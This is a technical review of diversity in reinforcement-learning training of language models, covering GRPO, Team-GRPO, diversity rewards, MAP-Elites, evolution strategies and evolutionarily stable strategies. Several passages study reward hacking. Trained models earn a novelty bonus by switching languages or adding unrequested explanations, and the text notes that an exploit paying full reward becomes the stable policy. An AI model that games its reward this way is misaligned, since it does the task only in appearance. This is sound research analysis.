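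| Method | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Poly-EPO, scoring pairs | – | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, GRPO made the model much worse than before training. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the model's samples gave the same option. REINFORCE without a group average ended at 0.131, so training without GRPO's baseline would have worked better here.

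The second test used open-ended prompts and multiplied quality by one plus twice the average embedding distance. Training ran three times for each group size. NoveltyBench's utility score adds up the quality of the new answers among ten samples and gives less weight to later ones.

| Model | Utility | Distinct answers out of ten | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
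| GRPO, groups of 2 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

In groups of two, increasing the weight of the diversity bonus made GRPO's answers less diverse, as the theory predicts. The bonus cancels within each pair, but it still multiplies the difference in quality between the two answers, most strongly when they are far apart.

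Which model is better depends on how people will use it. Someone who reads only one answer gets a better one from GRPO. When the prompt asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, GRPO produced 23 in seven of ten samples, while Team-GRPO produced six different primes, which is clearly better. But Team-GRPO also produced six different phones when the prompt asked for the single best first phone for a teenager, which is less obviously what a user would want.

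### When new wording counts as a new answer

A model can learn to exploit the way a diversity reward measures difference, as it can any other part of the reward. Li and colleagues found this when they replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. In mathematics, the model often earned the bonus by writing text in another language or adding reflections on how hard the problem was. Average pass@1 fell to 22.5%, below GRPO's 23.4%. On chat prompts, language model judges rated the answers about as highly as DARLING's, but only 3.59 out of ten were distinct on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.49 for DARLING.

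The classifier doesn't remove the incentive entirely. In one prompt, a user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets and said no explanation was needed. Before training, a 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it recommended Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several lines of reasons. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. But these unrequested explanations give the model more text to vary without changing its recommendation.

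If the measure of difference is too inaccurate, the reward can favor rewording an old method over using a new one. Suppose a model almost always uses one method, which always works, and the classifier mistakes a rewording of it for a new method with probability e. Under a DARLING-style reward, an answer that uses this method earns about e. A rare answer that uses a second method differs from everything else in the group, so on average it earns the second method's success rate, s. In a large group, GRPO therefore spreads the second method only if s is greater than e. If e is 50% and s is 40%, the model earns more by rephrasing the first method. This could be a serious problem in mathematics, where Lee and colleagues found that standard scores could rate a trivially rewritten equation as more different than a change of approach.

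EVOL-RL is especially vulnerable to rewarding trivial differences because it stretches the novelty scores in each group to fill the whole range. Even when all the majority answers are nearly identical, a tiny difference in wording can raise the reward from 0.5 to 1. This stretching also helps the model escape from a collapsed state, because the most unusual answer always earns more than the others.

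Counting exact duplicates removes the need to judge wording, but it can reward tiny changes to the outcome. IPS-GRPO, for example, counts two molecules as different even if their structures are nearly identical. Fitness sharing handles near-copies through its radius, but someone has to choose that radius. *Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization* (2015) also warns that the sharing function needs careful adjustment because it ties distance to fitness, and the two are meant to be independent.

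Correcting GRPO's update probably makes a good distance measure more important, because the model then responds to the whole bonus, including its flaws. Gao and colleagues partly checked for the effect of such flaws by training with embedding distance and testing with other measures. They used NoveltyBench, which has a separate classifier, and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 group and score a subset of the answers. Team-GRPO beat GRPO on both. In mathematics, pass@k is a stricter check, because rewording a wrong solution doesn't make its final answer right. DARLING and Poly-EPO both improved pass@k at large k, which is better evidence of useful diversity than a higher score from the classifier or judge used in their training.

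## Populations, archives and evolution strategies

A diversity reward encourages a single policy to vary its answers. Evolutionary algorithms can also preserve variety by storing many solutions and limiting which ones compete. Storing many solutions isn't enough by itself. Foxabbott's 30 candidates all competed with one another and lost their variety under strong selection.

### Islands, novelty search and MAP-Elites

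The island method splits the population into groups that evolve separately:

1. Divide the candidates among several islands.
2. On each island, copy the better candidates, alter the copies and drop the worse ones.
3. Occasionally copy a few candidates from one island to another.
4. Return to step 2.

Each island converges faster than a single large population would. By the takeover formula for draws of two, the best of 30 candidates fills a single population after about 119 replacements, but it needs only about 14 to fill an island of six. Islands are useful because five of them can converge on five different solutions. Migration lets them share discoveries, but if it happens too often, the islands behave like one population again.

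Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, ignores the score altogether:

1. Describe what each candidate does by a few numbers, such as where a robot ends up.
2. Compute its novelty, the average distance to the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of past ones.
3. Copy and alter the most novel candidates, and add some of them to the archive.
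4. Return to step 1, and stop if a candidate happens to solve the task.

Suppose four robots have stopped 1, 2, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor, and k is 3. Another robot that stops at 2 metres has a novelty of (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.33. One that stops at 8 metres has a novelty of (5 + 6 + 6)/3, or 5.67, so it gets copied even if it is further from the goal.

Selecting for novelty helps when the score is misleading. In Lehman and Stanley's harder maze, heading straight for the exit led into dead ends. Selecting robots that finished close to the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting for novelty solved it in 39. The drawback is that most tasks allow far more useless behaviours than a search could try.

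MAP-Elites, published by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune in 2015, uses both behaviour and score. It belongs to a family of methods called quality diversity, which look for many different solutions that are each as good as possible of their kind. The algorithm is short:

1. Divide the space of behaviours into a grid.
2. Pick a stored solution at random and alter it.
3. Measure the new solution's behaviour, to find its cell, and its score.
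4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it beats the solution already there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Return to step 2.

Here is a run on a grid of four cells, for programs that are short or long and use little or much memory:

| New program | Parent | Cell | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | short, little memory | 40 | stored |
| B | A | short, little memory | 35 | discarded, because A scores higher |
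| C | A | long, little memory | 30 | stored in an empty cell |
| D | C | long, much memory | 55 | stored in an empty cell |
| E | A | short, little memory | 45 | replaces A |
| F | D | short, much memory | 70 | stored in an empty cell |

The final archive holds C, D, E and F. A search that kept only the highest scorer would have discarded C, which scored lower than A, and would never have reached F by this route. Fitness sharing would have reduced the scores of similar programs, but in MAP-Elites a program competes only with others in its own cell, so a higher-scoring program in another cell can't displace it.

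Someone has to choose what the grid's dimensions measure. If they are unrelated to the method a solution uses, the archive preserves irrelevant variety, much as a crude diversity bonus rewards new wording. The number of cells also grows quickly with each added dimension, and a grid with ten intervals on each of six dimensions has a million cells.

### Language models that search over programs

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, combined an evolutionary archive with a language model. A person supplies a program that can score candidate functions. The system then repeats these steps:

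1. Pick an island and take a few high-scoring functions from it.
2. Put them in a prompt and ask the language model for a better version.
3. Run the new function, and store it on the same island if it works.
4. Periodically clear the weaker half of the islands and restart each one from a good function on a surviving island.

The language model replaces random mutation. FunSearch used this approach to find a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496. AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor, can edit whole programs, and its store of programs uses ideas from both MAP-Elites and islands. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice.

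These systems keep variety in the stored programs and leave the model's weights unchanged. Adding a successful program to the archive therefore doesn't make the model less likely to propose something else when the next prompt contains different examples. The model can still propose mostly a few kinds of edit, and the archive can't supply a program that no prompt would get the model to write.

### Research ideas scored by running them

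In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried both reinforcement learning and an AlphaEvolve-inspired search on the same two tasks. A language model proposed ideas for improving a training program, another component turned them into code, and the score came from running that code. One task was to improve a GRPO program that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The other was to speed up the training of a small language model from scratch.

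For reinforcement learning, they trained Qwen3-30B with GRPO, using groups of 256 ideas on the mathematics task and 128 on the other task. Ideas whose code failed received a reward of zero. On the mathematics task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 epochs, but the best reward in each epoch fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

On the other task, the average rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 epochs, again with no clear rise in the best. Two simple changes, swapping one normalisation layer for another and averaging a model's weights over recent training steps, made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 by the end. The model's reasoning before each idea also became much shorter. Ideas that followed longer reasoning had failed more often, probably because they were more complicated.

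The reward explains a lot of this. It was 1 divided by the model's loss, a measure of prediction error. The unmodified program had a loss of 3.255 and would have earned 0.307, while the best idea from the evolutionary search had a loss of 3.141 and would have earned 0.318. A 3.5% chance of the code failing would erase that idea's advantage in expected reward. If every idea that ran had only matched the original program, raising the share that ran from 63% to 80% would account for the whole increase in the average reward. GRPO was therefore improving the average, as it was meant to, and its convergence was premature only if the goal was to find one excellent idea.

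The evolutionary search began with a batch of new ideas. In each later round, part of the batch combined earlier ideas that had beaten the original program. For the rest, the model saw a random sample of past ideas and had to propose something completely different. The split started at half and half and gradually moved toward combining. After ten rounds at most, the best results were:

| Task | Original program | Evolutionary search | Best human result |
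|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to reach a target loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human results come from a Stanford course and a public speed competition. When GPT-5 wrote the ideas, the search also clearly beat generating the same number of ideas independently, so feedback from earlier rounds helped.

The comparison with GRPO isn't like for like, because the search used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which were much stronger than Qwen3-30B, the model that GRPO trained. Running the search with Qwen3-30B would show how much of the difference comes from the method. The search could also converge. Sonnet found in an early round that a plain policy gradient beat GRPO's objective in this setup and built on that in every later round, but its best result came in round two. Only Opus kept improving on both tasks. This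 search had no islands or grid, so it provides little evidence about whether those would have helped.

Si and colleagues also tried to fix the GRPO run. Showing the model examples from the previous epoch led to no significant early improvement. A bonus for length kept the reasoning long, but the reward stopped rising. A penalty for sharing words with the previous epoch's ideas kept the ideas varied, but the reward was not markedly better than before. They stopped these runs early, so the results don't rule out that a better diversity reward could work.

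### Populations of trained agents

A population can also consist of whole models. In population-based training, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, several copies of a model train in parallel with different settings, such as learning rates. The method periodically replaces a weak copy's weights and settings with those of a stronger one, then changes the settings slightly. This tunes a training run well, but the copying is ordinary selection, so after enough rounds every model may descend from the same ancestor.

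Diversity via Determinants, which Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues proposed in 2020, rewards the population for behaving differently as a whole. It compares the actions that agents choose in the same situations and puts the similarities in a matrix K, with 1 for identical behaviour and values near 0 for very different behaviour. Training then maximises a weighted combination of the agents' rewards and the determinant of K. For two agents with similarity s,

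det K = 1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s².

The determinant is 0.0975 for two similar agents with s = 0.95 and 0.96 for two different ones with s = 0.2. Its advantage over adding up distances appears with three agents. If two are exact copies and the third is completely different, the average pairwise distance, measured as 1 − s, is still 0.67. The determinant is zero, and the third agent can't raise it until the copies differ from each other.

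Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots controlled by small networks. Training and storing several full copies of a large language model would take a lot of compute and memory.

### Perturb the weights, score, average

Evolution strategies (ES) use a population in a different way. They keep only one model, and each update creates a temporary population of slightly altered copies:

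1. Draw N lists of random numbers ε₁ to ε_N, with one number for every weight in the model.
2. For each list, add σε_i to the weights, let the altered model answer some prompts, and record its average reward.
3. Standardise the N rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives z_i.
4. Change the original weights θ by α(1/N) Σ z_i ε_i, and discard the copies.

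With two weights and four copies, one update might look like this:

| Copy | ε for weight 1 | ε for weight 2 | Reward | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | −0.5 | 0.6 | +1.34 |
| B | +0.5 | +1.0 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
| C | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.3 | −1.34 |

The averages of zε are 0.78 for weight 1 and 0.22 for weight 2, so the update raises both, mostly weight 1.

The average estimates the gradient. For a single weight and a small σ, the reward F of an altered copy is roughly F(θ) + σεF′(θ). Multiplying by ε and averaging over many draws removes the first term, because ε averages zero, and leaves σF′(θ), because ε² averages one. With a larger σ, ES climbs a smoothed reward, averaged over nearby models.

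Researchers had long assumed that evolution strategies would not work for models with billions of weights, since earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with only millions. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made them work with a population of 30 altered copies of the model. Their program stores only the random seed for each copy, regenerates the random changes to its weights when needed, and applies them in place one layer at a time, so it needs little more memory than running the model. The copies answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

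They tested ES on Countdown, the number puzzle that Countdown-Code uses. ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven Qwen and Llama models, compared with 21.4 for GRPO. It even raised accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4% on a half-billion-parameter model that GRPO could barely train.

A replication suggests that much of this lead came from a weak GRPO baseline. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES program but a different GRPO implementation. The Countdown results for the two models that both groups trained were:

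| Model | ES, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | ES, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For Llama, the ES result barely changed, while the GRPO result more than doubled. Across this and three other mathematics tasks, Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead of ES in seven of eight comparisons, usually by about three or four points.

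### Computing cost

ES never computes a gradient, which saves both memory and arithmetic. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates that generating an answer of L tokens with a model of P weights takes about 2PL operations, and computing the gradient takes another 4PL. With a reference model for the KL penalty, GRPO uses 8PL operations per answer, while ES uses 2PL. ES with 32 copies therefore takes as much computation as GRPO with eight answers per prompt.

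Even with the same amount of arithmetic, ES can take longer, because in this comparison it has to write four times as many answers, and generating text one token at a time uses hardware less efficiently than computing gradients does. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standard ES often needs many GPU-hours, which means a long wait for anyone with only a few GPUs.

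Large populations run slowly on GPUs because every copy has its own weights, and a GPU is fast only when it can reuse the same numbers for many calculations. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues addressed this in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) with EGGROLL, which builds each random change to a weight matrix by multiplying two thin matrices. In the simplest case, changing a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million, and all the copies can share the original weights. For large populations of models with billions of weights, EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES, and its accuracy on reasoning tasks was competitive with GRPO.

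The simpler changes make the estimate almost no less accurate. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, prove that when reward is roughly linear in the weights, these changes add only 0.098% to the variance at this width. They also found a way to reduce noise with less compute. EGGROLL tests every random change twice, once added and once subtracted. Their version tests it once and compares the reward with the average of the other copies, much as RLOO does with answers. In the same training time, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with their version scored 7.9 points higher on GSM8K and 8.1 points higher on MATH-500 than with EGGROLL.

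### Coverage compared with GRPO

Two papers from August 2026 compared how many problems the trained models could solve given many attempts. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with GRPO and with ES, using a population of 32 for ES. On GSM8K, the GRPO models usually did better with a single attempt, the two were level at about two attempts, and the ES models did better with more. In the Qwen2.5 family, the base models eventually overtook the GRPO models as attempts increased, but they never overtook the ES models.

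For larger models and harder mathematics, Hayes and colleagues used published models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. They counted the problems that each seven-billion-parameter model gained or lost relative to its base model:

| Test | Gained, ES | Gained, RL | Lost, ES | Lost, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
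| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

On more than a quarter of the problems it lost, the RL model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. Evolution strategies (ES) also did better under majority voting as the number of answers grew. The advantage was smaller at 32 billion parameters, where ES clearly led on Minerva but was only competitive on the other two tests.

Ba and colleagues compared the two methods using the same amount of computation for each. They trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth, already a reasoning model, on harder mathematics. Each cell gives average pass@1, then average pass@32, across six tests for the first three models and four mathematics tests for the fourth.

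| Model | Base | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0%, 80.2% | 42.9%, 79.9% | 41.5%, 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1%, 78.6% | 47.1%, 77.0% | 45.9%, 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1%, 83.0% | 61.0%, 81.5% | 59.6%, 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7%, 77.4% | 52.9%, 78.0% | 49.9%, 78.9% |

ES had the highest pass@32 for all four models, and GRPO had the highest pass@1. Most of the pass@32 differences are small. The last row is an average of four tests, three of which have only 30 or 40 problems, so a single problem can move the average by up to 0.8 points.

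ES may partly preserve coverage by learning less. It improved pass@1 less than GRPO did for every model, and Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse, even on GSM8K. Yuan and colleagues found that coverage can keep falling after pass@1 levels off, so a fairer comparison would use the GRPO checkpoint whose pass@1 matches ES's. But learning less can't explain why ES solved more new problems in the larger comparison, or why it raised Llama's pass@32 above the base model's.

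The baselines were also basic. Hayes and colleagues ran GRPO for 500 steps with no KL penalty and the usual clipping limits, and Ba and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001. Reinforcement learning can avoid the loss with better recipes, as Yuan and colleagues did for a seven-billion-parameter model by weighting problems. Neither group compared ES with such a recipe. Hayes, Qiu and several of their co-authors work at Cognizant AI Lab, which develops the ES software they tested.

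Training with one method and then the other gave mixed results. The DeepSeek model, trained with ES for the first half of the updates and GRPO for the second, scored 52.3% with one attempt and 79.2% with 32, close to the best of both methods. Llama, trained in the same order, scored 76.5% with 32 attempts, lower than with either method alone.

### Why evolution strategies might keep more answers

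Ba and colleagues explain the result by the variety among the altered copies. If copy i solves a problem with probability p_i, drawing one answer from each of N copies succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N),

which is at least as high as drawing N answers from one model with the same average p. Two copies with success rates of 90% and 10% solve the problem 91% of the time between them, while two attempts by a model at 50% solve it 75% of the time.

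But ES discards the copies after each update, and users get only the central model. Ba and colleagues prove that this model can inherit the advantage if its success rates are close enough to those of a reward-weighted mixture of the copies. The condition is very strict. To guarantee any improvement at 32 attempts when the mixture is two percentage points better than the old model, the average KL divergence between the central model's success rates and the mixture's must be below 0.0000008. The advantage may well carry over under weaker conditions, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

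Hayes and colleagues suggest instead that ES moves the model to a region where small changes to the weights do little harm, and that such regions contain a broader set of solutions. It isn't obvious why robustness should increase diversity. The surest way to keep a correct answer the most probable after a random change to the weights is to make it much more probable than the alternatives, which would make the policy narrower.

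Greedy decoding offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 55% to the right answer and 45% to a wrong one. Greedy decoding always picks the right answer, which already earns the full reward, so the reward gives ES little pressure to change the probabilities further. GRPO samples its answers, so its average reward starts at 0.55 and keeps rising until the right answer is nearly certain. Hayes and colleagues used greedy decoding for all their ES training, and Ba and colleagues used it for the first three models in their table. On the fourth model, ES sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.6, so if its small lead there is real, greedy decoding can't be the whole explanation. Running ES both ways on one model would show how much the decoding matters.

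There is some direct evidence that ES changes a model's outputs less than GRPO does. Qiu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to give shorter answers. ES reached a reward of 0.919 with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.81. GRPO's best setting reached 0.911 with a divergence of 1.59, even though only GRPO had a penalty for diverging.

### Large changes to the weights

ES moves the weights much further than GRPO does, 41 to 44 times as far in Ba and colleagues' experiments. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) attributes much of this to a random walk in directions that hardly affect the reward, and Ba and colleagues adopt that explanation.

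The numbers fit that explanation well. Kaya and Hashemi's variance formula implies that an ES estimate with 32 copies for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 700 times as much noise as signal. With Ba and colleagues' settings, two passes through GSM8K take 234 updates, and noise alone would move a typical weight by about α√(234/32) × 0.67, or 0.00046. In the three models they trained this way, about half of the weights that changed moved by less than 0.0005. So nearly all the movement is what chance would produce, and only a small part of it is useful.

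Researchers disagree about whether this noise damages other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 Countdown examples and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. With ES, the model made most of its Countdown gains within about 200 updates. As training continued, its HellaSwag accuracy fell by around 10% from its peak, while it stayed stable under GRPO.

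Ba and colleagues blame overfitting to the small training set. Their own models, trained on all of GSM8K, showed no such general loss. On five other tasks, the average change in pass@32 was between +0.2 and +2.2 points with ES, and between −1.6 and −0.1 with GRPO. But on a single attempt, GRPO improved all three models by 0.7 to 2.3 points, while the change with ES ranged from −0.5 to +1.4.

The two studies differ in tasks, training length and amount of data, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Since the random walk grows with the square root of the number of updates, damage could also appear in longer runs on large datasets. Continuing Ba and colleagues' runs for several thousand updates, and including HellaSwag in the tests, would separate the two explanations.

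## Evolutionarily stable strategies

A training method may produce a varied policy and then lose the variety again. Biologists have a standard test for whether selection will preserve a population's behaviour once that behaviour is common. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, introduced it to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. (This is the George Price of the Price equation.)

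### The two conditions

Let E(s, t) be the average payoff to an individual that plays strategy s against an opponent that plays t. A strategy can be mixed, which means it picks among several actions at random with fixed probabilities, as a policy does. Strategy s is evolutionarily stable if every alternative t meets one of two conditions:

- Against s, t earns less than s does: E(t, s) < E(s, s).
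- Against s, t earns the same as s, but against t it earns less than s does: E(t, s) = E(s, s), while E(t, t) < E(s, t).

To see where these come from, let a small share ε of a population of s-players switch to t. The two types then average

s: (1 − ε) E(s, s) + ε E(s, t)

t: (1 − ε) E(t, s) + ε E(t, t).

When ε is small, the payoffs against s decide which type does better. If those are equal, the payoffs against t break the tie.

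A Nash equilibrium requires only that E(s, s) is at least E(t, s), so that nobody gains by switching alone. Evolutionary stability also requires that E(s, t) is greater than E(t, t) whenever those two payoffs are equal. Without this second condition, a rare strategy t that does as well against s as s does could spread by drift until its players often met one another.

Maynard Smith and Price's original paper contains an example of why ties matter. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting strategies. "Retaliator" fights harmlessly unless its opponent escalates, and "Mouse" never escalates and flees from danger. Against Retaliator, both strategies have an average payoff of 29.0, and they call Retaliator evolutionarily stable. But both also average 29.0 against Mouse, so Retaliator fails the tie-breaker given later in the same paper. Mouse's share of the population can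 therefore drift upward. Once it exceeds 7%, Retaliator scores lower than "Prober-Retaliator", which occasionally escalates to see if its opponent will fight back.

### Hawks and doves

In the textbook example of a stable mixture, two animals compete for a prize worth 2, and each plays one of two strategies, hawk or dove. Hawks always fight, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −6. Doves retreat from hawks and split the prize with other doves. When two hawks meet, each wins half the time, so they average (2 − 6)/2 = −2.

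| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −2 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If a share h of the population are hawks, a hawk averages −2h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 4h and a dove averages 1 − h. These are equal at h = 1/3, where both types average 2/3. Doves do better when h is above 1/3, and hawks do better when it is below.

Every strategy earns 2/3 against this mixture, so its stability depends on the tie-breaker. For an alternative that plays hawk with probability q,

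E(s, t) − E(t, t) = (1/3 − q)(1 − 3q) = 3(q − 1/3)²,

which is positive unless q is 1/3. The mixture is therefore evolutionarily stable. It can consist of animals that each play hawk a third of the time, which is the closer analogy to a language model sampling answers from one policy.

### Stability without diversity, and diversity without stability

The stable mixture of hawks and doves doesn't give the population its highest average payoff, since a population of doves would average 1. The stable outcome is worse in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0, so pure defection is stable. A population of defectors has no variety and earns a third of what a population of cooperators would.

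Standard rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, has no evolutionarily stable strategy. Any single move loses to another. Playing all three equally often is a Nash equilibrium, but it averages 0 against rock, and so does rock itself. To be evolutionarily stable, the mixture would have to do better against rock than rock does. Under replicator dynamics, the shares of the three moves circle around the equal mixture without settling on it, so all three survive.

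Rabani, Schulman and Sinclair prove a related result for two species with opposed interests in *Diversity in Evolutionary Dynamics*. If the species' game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, diversity keeps returning forever, although it can fall very low in between. If the game has a strict pure equilibrium, where either species would do worse by switching strategies alone, some starting populations lose their diversity permanently.

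### What is stable under an ordinary reward

In training, the policy plays the part of the population and each sampled answer is an individual. An ordinary reward doesn't depend on the other answers, so E(s, t) is just R(s), the average reward of policy s. The two conditions become

- R(s) > R(t), or
- R(s) = R(t) and R(s) > R(t).

The second condition is a contradiction, so a stable policy must earn strictly more than every other policy. This is possible only if a single answer is best and the policy always gives it.

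If two answers tie for best, as correct answers do in RLVR, no policy is stable, because selection doesn't favour any split between them over another.

Stability also doesn't depend on whether the highest-reward answer does the task. If an exploit always gets a reward of 1 and honest attempts average 0.9, always using the exploit is the stable policy.

To hold a mixture in place, an answer's reward has to fall as the answer becomes more common. Fitness sharing, which pays r_i/p_i, has this property. Let p* be the mixture proportional to reward, and S the sum of the rewards. If the population currently has some other mixture q, its average payoff is S, while an individual that samples its answers from p* averages

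S Σ (p*_i)²/q_i.

This sum is greater than 1 unless q equals p*, so selection favours a return to p*. With rewards of 1 and 0.5, for example, p* is 67% and 33%. If the population has drifted to 90% and 10%, playing p* earns 2.41, while the population average is 1.5.

A KL penalty works in a similar way, because it changes an answer's payoff to r − β log(π/π_ref), which falls as the policy makes the answer more likely. The penalty can therefore stabilise a split between answers with equal reward, which the reward alone can't do.

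*Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (2018) analyses a harsher rule, under which each of k explorers picks a site and gets its value f_i only if nobody else picks it. If each explorer picks site i with probability p_i, an explorer at that site expects f_i(1 − p_i)^(k−1). At the stable mixture, this expected value is equal for every site in use. The group's coverage, which is the expected total value of the sites it visits, is Σ f_i[1 − (1 − p_i)^k]. Increasing p_i raises coverage at the rate k f_i(1 − p_i)^(k−1), which is k times what one explorer expects at site i, so the stable mixture also gives the best coverage. With two explorers and sites worth 1 and 0.5, each should choose the better site two thirds of the time.

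A mixture can also do best without frequency-dependent reward if all the copies face the same random environment in each generation. In an example from *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), the environment rewards one action in 80% of generations and another in the remaining 20%, and only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. A population that always takes the first action dies out the first time the environment rewards the second. One that splits 80 to 20 grows fastest in the long run, although each copy succeeds only 68% of the time. This result depends on multiplying survival rates across generations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning averages rewards across samples and so still favours the action that succeeds 80% of the time. Brennan and colleagues support their theory with experiments on small neural networks.

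### Small populations favour harming rivals

An individual in a small population can get ahead by lowering everyone else's payoff, which is impossible in an infinite population because one individual can't change the average. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy to finite populations. Under this definition, a single newcomer invades if it earns more than the average of the others. Schaffer called the resulting behaviour "spiteful" and showed that it gets stronger as the population gets smaller.

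Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, gives an example in which four players in two pairs each earn 2. One player then changes strategy, which lowers its own payoff to −1 and its partner's to −10. The other three players now average (−10 + 2 + 2)/3 = −2, which is less than −1, so the new strategy can spread even though it reduced its user's payoff by 3.

Economists have calculated the size of the effect in models of contests for a prize. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) presents a model in which the stable level of effort with n potential contestants is n/(n − 1) times the Nash level, or twice as much with two contestants and 14% more with eight. If there are two contestants who always take part, and the chance of winning is proportional to effort, their total spending is half the value of the prize at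 the Nash level and all of it at the stable level.

Ireland describes such a population as playing a different game, in which each player's score is its own payoff minus the average payoff of the others. GRPO's advantage is this score multiplied by a constant and divided by the standard deviation. Gao and colleagues explicitly draw the connection to Schaffer, treating the sampled group as the population.

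The hawk–dove game shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every answer in a group of K plays every other answer and earns its average payoff. If the policy plays hawk with probability h, making one answer slightly more hawkish changes its own payoff at the rate 1 − 3h and the total payoff of its groupmates at the rate −(1 + 3h). GRPO gives the groupmates' payoff a weight of −1/(K − 1), so the push towards hawk is

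1 − 3h + (1 + 3h)/(K − 1),

which is zero at h = K/(3(K − 2)). For groups of two or three the push never turns negative, and the policy ends up all hawk.

| Update | Share of hawks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Team-GRPO | 0% | 1.00 |
| Own reward, no group average | 33% | 0.67 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 38% | 0.56 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 44% | 0.41 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 67% | −0.33 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 100% | −2.00 |

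Only the update that uses each answer's own reward reaches the mixture that Maynard Smith and Price would call evolutionarily stable. Team-GRPO achieves a higher total reward for the group, which is what it maximises, but a hawk could invade the result.

The distortion isn't always this bad. If a judge picks a winner from each pair of answers, one answer's gain is already the other's loss, so subtracting the others' average only rescales the update. Under the explorers' rule, where an answer earns its value only if no other answer in the group makes the same choice, GRPO's credit is f_i(1 − p_i)^(K−2). Groups of K therefore reach the best mixture for K − 1 explorers. The error is small in groups of eight, but in groups of two only the best option remains.

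Ireland's analysis also suggests a partial fix. When N players compete in separate games of n players each, the weight on harming opponents in one's own game is (n − 1)/(N − 1) of its full value. So if a program scored diversity within groups of four but calculated the baseline from 16 answers to the same prompt, the pressure towards spite would fall to a fifth of its full value.

### Adding mutation to the learning rule

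Replicator dynamics can leave a population circling, as in rock-paper-scissors. Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, address this with a learning rule that approximates replicator–mutator dynamics:

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄) + M(c_i − x_i),

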